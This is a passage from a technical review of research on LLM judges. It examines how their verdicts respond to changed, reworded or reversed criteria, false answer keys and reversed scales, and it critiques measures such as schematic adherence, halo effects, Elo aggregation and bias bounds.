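Some of the same models did much worse when the criterion favored bad answers. Pitis and colleagues took other pairs with known winners and told the judges that they were looking for bad examples, so poor answers should get higher ratings. On one of these datasets, Preference Bench, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the known winner fell from 85.4% to 30.9%, where full compliance would have lowered it to 14.6%. Agreement for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B fell only from 88.3% to 86.5%, although the model had scored 85.0% on pairs like the pizza one. It could evidently look for a different good quality when told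 to, but not treat a bad answer as the winner.

### Criterion families

The pizza criteria differ in both meaning and wording, so they can't show which one changed the verdict. In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar separated the effects of meaning and wording with criterion families. Each family contains one question, two answers and four versions of the criterion: a base version, two paraphrases of it, and a reversed version under which the other answer should win.

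In the main task, both answers are true two-sentence biographies of the same person, assembled from the public database Wikidata. They share an occupation and differ in one other fact, which is a notable work, an award or a field. In one pair, one biography gives the author Loretta Graziano Breuning's field as happiness and the other gives it as management. The base rubric gives more weight to happiness, and the reversed rubric to management. The judge only has to find the fact with the larger weight, so it doesn't need to know anything about Breuning.

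Uyar ran every version with the biographies in both orders, took the log-probability that the judge gave to each biography's letter, and averaged it over the two orders. The biography with the higher average won, and ties counted as errors. The results use four measures:

base accuracy = families with the base verdict right / all families

group criterion fidelity = families with all four verdicts right / all families

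criterion sensitivity = families with base and reversed verdicts right / families with the base verdict right

wording stability = families with base and both paraphrase verdicts right / families with the base verdict right

The table shows results on 600 families, including results for a stricter prompt that told the judge more forcefully to follow the criterion. The last column is the share of criterion versions for which the winner differed between the two orders.

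| Judge and prompt | Base right | All four right | Criterion sensitivity | Wording stability | Orders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, standard | 78.3% | 49.8% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, strict | 86.3% | 67.0% | 84.9% | 92.7% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 72.7% | 21.7% | 42.9% | 77.5% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strict | 57.7% | 13.2% | 39.9% | 67.6% | 99.8% |

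Qwen's base accuracy is 78.3%, and it got all four right in 49.8% of families. That is a smaller fall than independent errors at its base rate would produce, since they would have left it with all four right in only 38% of families. Its criterion sensitivity of 74.0% is also close to its base accuracy, so most of its trouble with reversed rubrics seems to reflect its ordinary error rate.

Llama got 21.7%, below the 28% that independent errors would have produced. When it was right on the base rubric, it was right on the reversed one only 42.9% of the time, which is below chance. Uyar's figures also imply that it was right on at most about 58% of the reversed rubrics. It got both versions right in 0.727 × 0.429, or 31%, of families, and could have got the reversed version right in at most the other 27%, where it got the base version wrong. A judge that went only by the weights should do about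 equally well on both versions, so some of Llama's 72.7% accuracy on the base rubrics came from something else that happened to favour the base winner.

### How much of the failure was order dependence?

Uyar attributes much of the failure to the order of the biographies. Llama chose the first one 92% of the time with the standard prompt and 99.4% of the time with the strict one. It could still beat chance because averaging over the two orders cancels a constant position preference. Suppose a judge favours the first biography by 3 points of log-probability and the right biography by 0.2. The right one leads by 3.2 when it comes first and trails by 2.8 when it comes second, so it wins by an average of 0.2. Dropping every verdict that changed with the order, as Cao and colleagues did, would have removed almost all of Llama's data.

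Uyar examined 50 failures per model under the standard prompt and classed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's as order effects. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. For Llama, order changed at least one verdict in 599 of the 600 families, so an audit would find order dependence in its failures whatever their cause. For Qwen, order changed a verdict in 69% of families (416), and Uyar attributed almost the same share of its audited failures to order (68%). Uyar also classed failures as order effects when they could have counted as failures to follow the criterion.

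A better comparison uses the 184 families in which order never changed Qwen's verdict. Qwen got the base rubric right and at least one other version wrong in 21.7% of these families, compared with 31.5% of the rest and 28.5% overall. If the rate had been 21.7% in the rest too, the total number of these failures would have fallen by only about a quarter. Even that may overstate the effect of order, because the closest comparisons are probably both harder and more sensitive to order.

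The strict prompt raised the share of families in which Qwen got all four versions right from 49.8% to 67.0%, but it made Llama worse on every measure. Hu and colleagues also got unreliable results when they told GPT-3.5 to consider only the stated criterion. Uyar tested only two small open models, so these rates may not carry over to the larger judges that most developers use.

### How far the preference moves

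Editing the criterion can move a judge a long way towards the other answer without changing its verdict. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the judge moves. Its judge, LatentGRM-8B, reasons in a sequence of numerical vectors instead of text, which makes it about six to seven times faster than a comparable judge that writes out its evaluation.

The experiment used 398 pairs of answers, each with a rubric of several criteria. A separate model, GLM-5.2, edited one criterion in two ways, once to paraphrase it and once to change its meaning. For a question about who created Superman, the original criterion calls for a concise answer, the paraphrase for a brief one without extraneous information, and the changed version for thorough, enriching detail. One answer is a single sentence and the other is a paragraph, so the paragraph should do better under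 the changed criterion.

Changing the criterion's meaning moved the judge's preference towards the intended answer by an average of 4.58 in log-odds. This multiplies the odds by about 98, enough to raise an answer's chance of winning from 10% to 92%. Paraphrasing the criterion moved the preference much less.

The criterion also affected the judge's reasoning. Yuan and colleagues saved the vectors the judge produced under the changed rubric and inserted them into a new prompt with the original rubric. The preference still moved by 2.75, 60% as much as when the rubric was changed.

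This is good evidence that judges respond to the criterion, but weaker evidence that their verdicts stay stable when it is reworded. Positive and negative shifts cancel in the averages, so a paraphrase that pushed half the preferences strongly one way and half equally strongly the other way would average to zero. Yuan and colleagues also did not report how many verdicts flipped. Because the other criteria remain in the rubric, a correct judge might reasonably keep its verdict after a single edit.

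### Reversing a pass-or-fail criterion

Some judges decide whether a single answer meets a criterion, rather than comparing answers. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, works this way, with criteria written by clinicians. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench to test a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. They edited the answer in one experiment and the criterion in another.

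In the first, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it. The judge passed the answer meant to satisfy the criterion and failed the other in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It did the reverse in 17.8%, passed both in 21.7% and failed both in 22.7%. Coin flips would produce 25% for each outcome, so the judge was somewhat better than random. The result shows that the judge often couldn't tell whether an answer met a criterion, or that Mistral-7B often failed to write what it was asked for. It doesn't show how the judge responds to a new criterion, because the criterion stayed the same within each pair.

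The second experiment kept the answers the same and used Mistral-7B to reverse the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of 1,000 answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of a similar set written by Llama. Nearly all the other answers failed under both versions of the criterion (82.4% of all Gemma's answers and 64.7% of all Llama's).

A judge can be right to fail an answer under both the original criterion and the reversed one. Suppose the original requires the correct starting dose of a drug and the reversed one requires a wrong dose. An answer that gives no dose should fail both. A correct judge would therefore change 100% of its verdicts only if every reversed criterion were the exact negation of the original, and a manual check of Mistral-7B's edits may not have guaranteed that.

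The answers that passed are more revealing, because no answer should satisfy both a criterion and its opposite. Of Gemma's answers, 51 passed the first version of the criterion, and 8 of these (16%) also passed the other. Of the 949 that failed the first version, 125 (13%) passed the other. For Llama's answers, the corresponding rates were 31% and 28%. Passing the first version thus did not lower an answer's chance of passing its supposed opposite. Even the changed verdicts, which Bagaria and colleagues counted as successes, are about as common as they would be if the judge's two verdicts were unrelated.

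### Overruling the answer key

A criterion can also contradict the judge's own answer to a question. In many benchmarks, "correct" means matching the key, a reference answer in the prompt. Changing the key changes which answers are correct, and the judge only has to compare two short texts.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 judges in *Judging Against the Reference*. Each question had a real key and a false key, with one answer matching each. The judge marked both answers correct or incorrect under each key. Some false keys were random. For example, a question about the best goalkeeper might have the key "Joyce John II", who never played football. Others were plausible but wrong, such as a different famous goalkeeper. The table shows how accuracy changed when a false key replaced the real one on SciQ, a set of science questions.

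| Judge | Random false key | Plausible false key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The largest losses came from judges rejecting answers that matched the false key. But a judge that rejected every answer would still score 50%, so Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 36.2%, must also have accepted the real answer at least 28% of the time, even though that answer contradicted the key.

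These judges could apply a changed key. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own mistaken answer as the false key, accuracy was almost the same as with the real key. The judges also departed from the key less often on questions about fast-changing facts, where their beliefs were probably weaker. This resembles the strong form of halo, except that the criterion was displaced by a belief about the facts rather than by a general impression of the answer.

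A human grader who found Joyce John II in the key might also suspect a misprint. The plausible keys are a fairer test, and the losses there were smaller, though still large for GPT-4o. Facts change after a model's training ends, so if a developer updates the key and the judge doesn't follow it, the judge will mark up-to-date answers as wrong.

Stronger instructions to rely on the key reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ with random keys from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although it helped a little when the false keys were plausible. When the key was absurd, the extra reasoning apparently gave GPT-4o more opportunity to use its own knowledge. The models trained to reason, GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen, did far better, and GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The effect of reasoning therefore seems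 to depend on how a model learned to do it.

Uyar also swapped answer keys in a second task and found far fewer failures. Qwen2.5-14B got all four versions right in 98.3% of families and Llama-3.1-8B in 97.2%. The difference may come from the format, since Uyar's judges had to choose one of two answers and couldn't reject both, as many of Lee and colleagues' judges apparently did. The judges still overrode the key in a few cases. For example, Qwen chose the dobra as the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe every time, even when the key was the Eastern Caribbean dollar. The strict prompt, which was very unreliable on the biographies, eliminated Qwen's remaining errors on this task.

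### Same meaning, different wording

The other half of the test needs rewordings that preserve the meaning. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had to withdraw the first version of their benchmark, partly because one prompt swapped the meanings of yes and no, which made judges that answered it correctly look unstable. The rebuilt version has 880 items and pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Automated checks cover the permitted answers and their meanings, but no independent person or model has confirmed that both instructions in each pair call for the same judgment.

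Each of 25 judges received each item under both wordings and again under an identical prompt, so the researchers could subtract ordinary noise:

cost of rewording = agreement across wordings − repeat agreement

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points for ratings of a summary's coherence, 5.7 for factuality, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Much of the difference comes from the five-point scale used for coherence, which offers more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced those ratings to high or low, the loss shrank to 7.4 points. When they treated models from the same company as related evidence, only the coherence and factuality losses were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important. The judges included no OpenAI models.

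Subtracting noise has a drawback, because a noisy judge has less agreement to lose. If *p* and *q* are a judge's probabilities of giving each verdict under the two wordings, the expected cost on an item is:

−½ × sum of (p − q)² over the possible verdicts

If a perfectly repeatable judge always gives a 4 under one wording and a 3 under the other, its agreement falls from 100% between repeats of the same wording to 0% between the two wordings. If a noisy judge gives a 4 with probability 60% and a 3 with probability 40%, and the new wording reverses those probabilities, its agreement falls only 4 points, from 52% to 48%, even though its most common verdict also changes from 4 to 3. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results from judges whose repeat agreement is below 90%.

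This complicates a related result about numerical scales. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent" and reversed the other levels to match. The criterion means the same, but the judge has to give a different number. To compare the two scores, they converted the reversed score *s* to 6 − *s*. They also used repeat agreement as the baseline.

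Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than 2 points in 30 of 35 cases. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score on 97.7% of identical reruns but on only 80.8% after the reversal, a loss of 16.9 points. GPT-4o-mini lost 24.9 points and GPT-5.4 lost 4.2. All three evidently used the new labels most of the time, since a judge that kept giving its old number would agree with itself only when that number was 3, the midpoint. But GPT-5.4 repeated its own scores on only 86.2% of identical reruns, below Bellibatlu and colleagues' cut-off, so its small loss may partly reflect noise. After the reversal, it matched its original scores on 81.9% of items, only slightly more than Gemma's 80.8%.

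For six of the seven judges, coherence or relevance was worst affected on SummEval, and consistency with the source article was least affected. Kim and colleagues suggest that criteria are more robust when the judge can check them against something outside itself. They note exceptions, such as safety, which was not robust on another benchmark despite fairly explicit criteria. They also found that averaging the scores from both scales slightly improved agreement with human ratings of individual answers in 13 of 14 cases. For Gemma on SummEval, the rank correlation rose from 0.394 to 0.408. Some of that gain may come simply from averaging two runs.

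## How much of the overall verdict do the criterion verdicts explain?

Editing a criterion tests whether a judge's verdict depends on it. A researcher can also have a judge score two answers on several criteria and then give an overall verdict, and check whether the verdict follows from the scores. If the judge rates the curt pasta answer higher on correctness and rates the two answers equal on every other criterion, its scores don't support an overall verdict for the friendly answer. This check is easy to run because it needs no human labels, but without them it only tests whether the judge is consistent with itself.

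### Correlations across models

In Arena-Hard, a judge compares each model's answers to 500 user prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, rewrote the judging prompt to ask for a verdict on each of five criteria before the overall verdict, and to tell the judge not to mix the criteria. They then scored every model on each criterion and correlated these scores with the models' overall scores. The table shows the averages over four judges.

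| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges weight the criteria very unequally even when the prompt doesn't tell them to. But the correlation between a criterion's score and the overall score doesn't show how much weight the judge gave that criterion. If the models with the best style also give the most complete answers, style will correlate with the overall score even if the judge considers only completeness.

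Correlations across models can also hide disagreement on single answers. Suppose three models beat the baseline on style in 30, 50 and 70 of 100 answers, and on correctness in 30, 50 and 70 as well. The two criteria correlate perfectly across the models, but the middle model's 50 style wins and 50 correctness wins could be on entirely different answers.

Averaging clearly affects how strongly safety correlates with style. In an appendix, Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind a set of correlated scores, on 12,000 single judgments by GPT-4o. Safety shared only 4% of its variance with the underlying quantities. The results imply a correlation of about 0.14 between safety and style on single judgments. Across models, however, safety correlated at 0.727 with an overall score that was practically identical to the style score. Correctness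 and style correlated at about 0.81 even on single judgments, so averaging didn't create the close relation between them.

### Sarcasm and wrong facts

Feuer and colleagues also edited the answers of their highest-scoring model, a version of Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The model's score, which is based on how often it beats the baseline, fell by 96% when they made the answers sarcastic, 63% when they compressed them, 13% when they inserted a factual error, and 8% when they made the wording repetitive.

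The edits differ greatly in size, so this does not prove that the judge gives more weight to tone than to truth. The researchers introduced factual errors by changing one important fact per answer. In a long plan for a chatbot that reads spreadsheets and PDFs, for instance, one line now recommends formatting the data inconsistently, and everything else is still right. The sarcastic version has jeers in nearly every line. The style criterion also asked for a friendly, conversational tone, so a judge that followed the prompt should have penalised sarcasm. Compression removed tips and code comments, which may have made the answers less complete as well as more concise.

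The published losses cover only the overall score. If the correctness scores fell sharply while the overall score barely moved, GPT-4o-mini must have detected the errors and given them little weight. If the correctness scores didn't move either, it probably failed to detect them.

### Schematic adherence

A year later, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, moved from correlations across models to single judgments. They measured schematic adherence, the share of variance in a judge's overall verdicts that a regression on its criterion scores explains. The judge used five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", for each criterion and for the overall verdict, and Feuer and colleagues converted the labels to numbers from 1 to 5. With *c*₁ to *c*₅ as the criterion scores, the linear regression is:

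overall verdict = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + b₃c₃ + b₄c₄ + b₅c₅ + residual

The polynomial regression adds the square of each criterion score and the product of every two. The squares let a large lead on a criterion count for more or less than its proportional share. The products let the weight of one criterion depend on the score for another, as when style matters only if both answers are correct. For either regression:

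R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared deviations of the verdicts from their average)

Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values, and the unexplained variance is 1 minus that.

| Judge | Unexplained | Linear R² | Polynomial R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.703 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | 0.518 | 0.554 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 51.9% | 0.459 | 0.481 |
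| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 70.8% | 0.260 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 |

Feuer and colleagues take the unexplained variance as evidence that many judges don't apply the rubric they are given. The polynomial regression includes the linear one as a special case, so its R² can never be lower on the data used to fit it, and taking the larger of the two values always means taking the polynomial's. This does little harm here. The benchmark collects about 1,000 judgments per model, and with 10,000 judgments, 15 useless extra terms would raise R² by less than 0.002. The observed gains were between 0.022 and 0.037, so the extra terms capture a little. With fewer judgments, a researcher should test the regression on data it wasn't fitted to, as Cao and colleagues do when they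 predict judges' verdicts from separately collected attribute readings.

For comparison, *Autorubric* (2026) ran a similar regression on coursework that teaching assistants had marked with a checklist. On three questions, the checklist explained between 98.5% and 99.4% of the variance in scores. On the fourth, it explained only 54.2%, partly because the assistants had given 13 students full marks for a correct answer without ticking any of the criteria. A low R² can therefore result from how people recorded their marks, even when the marks themselves are right.

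### Why an obedient judge can have low adherence

Random variation in the verdict limits R², however well the judge applies its criteria. Suppose a judge's criterion scores favour answer A in half of the pairs and answer B in the other half, and its overall verdict agrees with them in 90% of pairs and is reversed at random in the other 10%. With A coded as 1 and B as −1, the best possible prediction of the verdict is 0.8 when the scores favour A and −0.8 when they favour B. R² is then 0.8², or 0.64, which leaves 36% of the variance unexplained.

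If the judge reverses a share *e* of its verdicts, the highest possible value is:

R² = (1 − 2e)²

By this formula, a judge that reversed about 7% of its verdicts would get GPT-4o-mini's 26.2%, and one that reversed 13% would get GPT-3.5 Turbo's 44.6%. DeepSeek's figures without reasoning correspond to reversing 32% to 35% of verdicts. These equivalents are only rough because the real judges had five labels. Still, GPT-4o-mini's adherence looks fairly good, while DeepSeek's verdicts were only loosely connected to the scores it had just given.

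Verdicts on this benchmark are noisy. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) ran GPT-4.1 several times at temperature 0 on 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. On average, 21.2% of the outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed between two identical runs, and kappa was 0.763. If kappa is a fair guide to the reliability of these verdicts, fixed properties of the answers could explain at most about three quarters of the variance in the verdicts.

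That limit doesn't carry over directly to schematic adherence, because Feuer and colleagues' judges gave all six scores in one reply. A rerun may raise an answer's criterion scores and overall verdict together, in which case the regression still fits. Only randomness that enters after the judge has written its criterion scores lowers R². The judge can also use those scores when it decides on the verdict. Both effects should raise adherence, which makes DeepSeek's result harder to explain away. To measure the remaining noise, a researcher could put a finished set of criterion scores in the prompt and ask for the overall verdict several times.

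The regression also uses the same weights for every task, whereas the 2025 prompt told the judge to decide how much each criterion mattered for the task at hand. Suppose a judge goes entirely by correctness on half of the tasks and entirely by style on the other half, exactly as it should. If the two scores vary equally and correlate at *r*, then:

R² = (1 + r) / 2

If its criterion scores are uncorrelated, this perfectly obedient judge has an adherence of only 50%. If they correlate at about 0.81, as GPT-4o's scores for correctness and style did, its adherence is about 90%. Changing weights could therefore explain some of the missing variance, but would explain most of it only if the judge's criterion scores were much less correlated than GPT-4o's. Feuer and colleagues define a version with separate weights for each cluster of questions, but their headline figures use one set of weights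 throughout.

R² also depends on how much the answers differ. If the criterion scores account for a variance of 1 and noise adds 0.25, R² is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. If the answers are closely matched and the criterion scores account for only 0.25, the same judge with the same noise has an R² of 0.5. The first set of models in the study ranges from the tiny OPT-125M to GPT-4, which should produce a wide spread. The judges with reasoning switched on graded other sets, so the R² values in the table don't cleanly compare them with GPT-4o-mini.

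When a program couldn't extract a score from a reply, Feuer and colleagues recorded "no preference". This happened in 0.06% of cases for GPT-4o-mini but in 13% to 17% for DeepSeek on the first two sets without reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety score was missing in 33% of cases. Suppose the criterion scores predict the overall verdict perfectly, except in a share *f* of records where they are tied and the overall verdict is real. If wins and losses balance, R² falls to about 1 − *f*. With *f* at 17%, R² would be 0.83, far above DeepSeek's 0.126. If the whole reply was unreadable, all six scores became ties, which fit the regression quite well. Failed extraction probably lowered DeepSeek's adherence somewhat, but it can't account for most of the unexplained variance.

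An error in matching letters to answers would distort R² much more. If a program reversed the criterion labels but not the overall label whenever the answers appeared in swapped order, half of the overall verdicts would have the wrong sign and R² would drop to almost zero. The published results show no sign of such an error, but an R² as low as 0.095 is worth checking against the raw replies.

### How a halo effect raises adherence

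A judge can also achieve high adherence by copying its general impression into every criterion score. A judge with a good impression of the friendly pasta answer might rate it higher on correctness, completeness and style, and then prefer it overall. Its verdict would follow perfectly from its scores, even though the correctness score would be wrong.

The leakage model makes the problem exact. Suppose a judge's overall verdict is simply its general preference *g*, which depends on length and has nothing to do with the five criteria. Each criterion score is again (1 − k)d + kg. If *g* and the five true differences are independent and vary equally, the regression gives:

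R² = 5k² / (5k² + (1 − k)²)

| Leakage *k* | Adherence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 99% |

With no leakage, the judge scores every criterion perfectly but bases its overall verdict only on which answer is longer, so its adherence is zero. With a leakage of 0.8, it still picks the longer answer and its criterion scores are nearly useless, but its adherence is almost perfect. A developer who chose judges by adherence would prefer the judge with the worse criterion scores.

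Low adherence and a halo effect are different faults, and each tends to make the other harder to detect. Feuer and colleagues report both low adherence and rank correlations above 0.93 between most criteria. In the leakage model, a correlation of 0.94 between criterion scores on single judgments corresponds to 99% adherence. Most of their judges had low adherence, which therefore suggests that the criterion scores were less alike on single judgments than in the rankings, or that the overall verdicts departed from the impression the criteria shared.

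Some of the qualities being graded may really occur together, so the high correlations don't prove a halo effect. Correlated criteria can also each be useful. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), two of five criteria correlated at 0.74 over 210 attempts, and the five probably reflected only two or three underlying qualities. But each criterion added information to the decision to accept or reject an attempt, three of them mainly by blocking attempts near the pass mark.

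Feuer and colleagues combine such signs into a second measure, psychometric validity. It averages the consistency of each criterion's scores across questions with two measures of how distinct the criteria are. They measure consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a standard statistic for tests with many items. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* points out that errors a judge repeats can raise alpha, so the judge with the highest alpha need not be the most accurate. It proposes calculating the same statistic on error-free labels for comparison. In its experiment, a closely related statistic was 0.522 on a judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones, although the judge got 4.7% of its decisions wrong. Researchers could similarly compare a judge's adherence with that of human graders. If human criterion scores explain only 70% of human overall verdicts on the same answers,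 74% is not unusual for a judge.

Correlated criteria also make the individual weights hard to estimate, though they don't affect R². If correctness and style correlate at 0.95, a formula with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives nearly the same predictions as one with the weights swapped, and using the wrong one lowers R² by less than 4 points. Each estimated weight is about 3.2 times as uncertain as it would be if the criteria were unrelated. With thousands of judgments, the weights may still be precise enough. With a dozen models, a regression gives far too little support for a claim that a judge weights style more than correctness.

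### What Elo scores hide

Arena-Hard's ranking gives each model a single number. It first turns verdicts into wins and losses, counting a strong preference as three wins. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each model a rating that predicts how often it beats another. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the prediction is:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

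When Feuer and colleagues ran their regressions on the resulting rankings instead of the raw verdicts, the linear R² was 0.998 and the polynomial R² was 1.000. They argue that converting verdicts to rankings creates an illusion of stability. In particular, the conversion assumes that preferences are transitive, so a model that beats the baseline by a larger margin must also beat a model with a smaller margin.

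However, averaging alone could produce most of this jump. Suppose differences between models account for 10% of the variance in single verdicts and match the criterion scores exactly, while the other 90% is independent noise. R² for single verdicts is then 0.10. Averaging 1,000 verdicts per model divides the noise variance by 1,000, which raises R² to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.0009), or about 0.99, without any Elo conversion. Every model in Arena-Hard faces the same baseline, so the verdicts contain no cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) that the conversion could hide. Transitivity matters only when someone uses the ratings to rank two models that the judge never compared directly.

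The polynomial's perfect fit may mean even less. With five criteria, it has 21 coefficients, but the first set contains only 12 models. If each model supplies one data point, the polynomial will fit any numbers exactly, and the linear regression would reach an average R² of about 0.45 on random scores.

Noise that cancels out is usually fine for a ranking, but not when the single verdicts serve as training labels or when someone wants to know whether the judge follows a criterion. Yorke gave GPT-4.1 new criteria that put factual and technical accuracy first, and the average score for the model under test moved by only 0.49 points out of 100, even though 26.9% of the outcomes changed, in both directions. Most of those changes were noise, since identical reruns of the two prompts changed about 20% of outcomes on average, but the new criteria accounted for roughly another 6.7 percentage points.

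Averaging does not guarantee a stable rank either. In three identical runs with Yorke's default prompt, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, because several models near it had almost the same score.

### From adherence to a bound on bias

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, use schematic adherence to limit the influence of bias on a judge's scores. They convert it into a sensitivity:

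sensitivity = √(1 − R²)

This comes to 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and up to 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The aim is a guarantee that an irrelevant change, such as new formatting in one answer, will rarely move the list of scores by more than a chosen distance τ:

probability(distance between the scores before and after the change > τ) ≤ δ

To meet it, they pull every score towards a common centre and then add random noise. The pull multiplies each score's distance from the centre by α, which must satisfy:

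α < τ / (sensitivity × √(2/δ))

Their main results use τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. With these values, a sensitivity of 0.51 requires an α below 0.07, which shrinks a one-point difference between two scores to less than 0.07 points. After this shrinking, the scores of four judges on Arena-Hard still correlated with the original rankings at 61% to 99%.

Shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change their order, and the guarantee holds however little noise the user chooses. If a judge ranks a friendly but false answer above a correct one, the false answer will usually still score higher after treatment, but by a smaller margin.

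It's also doubtful that √(1 − R²) belongs in this guarantee. The proof depends on how far the scores move when something irrelevant changes. Feuer and colleagues measure this for formatting by rewriting answers and judging them again, but adherence comes from a regression on unchanged answers. A judge that applies an unusual rule with complete consistency can have low adherence, and therefore high sensitivity, even if formatting never affects its scores. A judge that copies its general impression into every criterion has a sensitivity near zero, however biased that impression is. Feuer and colleagues do say that the guarantee covers only the given set of comparisons and biases no larger than the measured ones, and that it doesn't cover accuracy.

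## Do judges see answers differently or weigh them differently?

When two judges disagree about which pasta answer is better, one may have missed the wrong boiling point, or both may have detected it but one may give it less weight than friendliness. Overall verdicts alone can't distinguish these cases. Schematic adherence can't either, because the judge gives all its scores in one reply.

Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by requesting each comparison in a separate call. They distinguish perception (which answer a judge rates as having more of an attribute) from prioritisation (how much that attribute counts towards the judge's overall verdict). Their answer pairs come from 17 public datasets, and their 21 judges range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

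### Estimating a judge's weights

For each pair, a judge has 87 attribute readings. A reading *s* is 1 if the judge says in both orders that answer A has more of the attribute, −1 if it says so of answer B both times, and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then finds the weights *w* that best predict the judge's own overall verdicts. In outline:

log-odds of picking A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₇s₈₇

The fit includes a penalty on large weights, which helps when attributes overlap as much as "depth" and "detail level" do. On pairs kept out of the fitting, the regression predicted 82.2% of overall verdicts on average, from 71.8% for the weakest of 19 judges to 87.0% for Gemma-4-31B. (This analysis leaves out the two small models with a strong position preference.)

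One prompt asks for the best home workout routine. The first answer says that it depends on a person's weight, fitness and training history, and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer. The second lists six exercises, including squats and chin-ups, and adds some ideas for cardio. All 21 judges found the second answer more specific, 19 found that it used more examples, and 20 found that the first answer qualified its claims more. No judge gave a stable verdict the other way on any of these criteria. But overall, 10 judges preferred the first answer and 11 preferred the second.

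Two judges with the same readings of a pair of answers can favor different answers if they weigh those readings differently. Suppose one answer is a list that is more specific and gives more examples, while the other qualifies its claims more. If one judge gives specificity a weight of 1.0, examples 0.5 and qualification 0.8, its log-odds of picking the list are 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, a 67% chance. If another judge's weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 1.2, its log-odds are 0.4 + 0.2 − 1.2 = −0.6, a 35% chance.

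### How much do judges agree on attributes?

When two of the 19 judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons for which both had a stable reading, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. Cao and colleagues call this a hidden consensus, meaning that judges mostly agree on how two answers differ even when they disagree about which is better.

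However, the consensus depends heavily on counting only stable readings. When the winners differed, both judges had a stable reading on only 22% of comparisons, or about 19 of the 87 attributes. Dropping unstable readings removes a lot of noise from the attribute readings but none from the overall verdicts. If every reading were wrong 20% of the time at random, two judges would agree on 68% of single readings. If they kept only the readings that came out the same twice, they would agree on 89% without either judge being any better at seeing the differences.

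Cao and colleagues ran this check themselves. With stable readings, judges agreed on 90.7% of attribute comparisons and 77.1% of overall verdicts on the same pairs. With a single reading per attribute, the two rates were almost equal, at 76.5% for attributes and 76.7% for overall verdicts. When "no stable reading" counted as a third possible answer, agreement was lower on attributes (average kappa 0.425) than on overall verdicts (0.491). Judges evidently often disagree about whether two answers differ on an attribute at all, but when both see a clear difference, they usually agree on its direction.

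Seven people showed a similar pattern on 23 pairs, agreeing on 92.3% of attribute comparisons but only 62.1% of overall preferences. For a question about stand mixers, all seven found one answer more concise and the other more vivid, but they split three to three on which was better, with one abstention. However, 21 of the 23 pairs were chosen because the judge models disagreed about the winner, which makes low overall agreement more likely. On the other two pairs, which were controls, people agreed on every overall preference but only 84.7% of attribute comparisons.

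### Correctness is the weak spot

The 85.9% figure also pools very different attributes. An attribute is counted each time both judges have a stable reading on it, so easily visible ones such as length dominate. The attributes also overlap, since a longer answer will usually have more detail, depth and breadth, so agreement on 19 attributes may amount to agreement on three or four things. The table shows a selection of attributes for all 21 judges.

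| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Both readings stable, different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Detail level | 94.4% | 92.5% | 44.1% |
| Hallucination rate | 88.8% | 89.2% | 13.6% |
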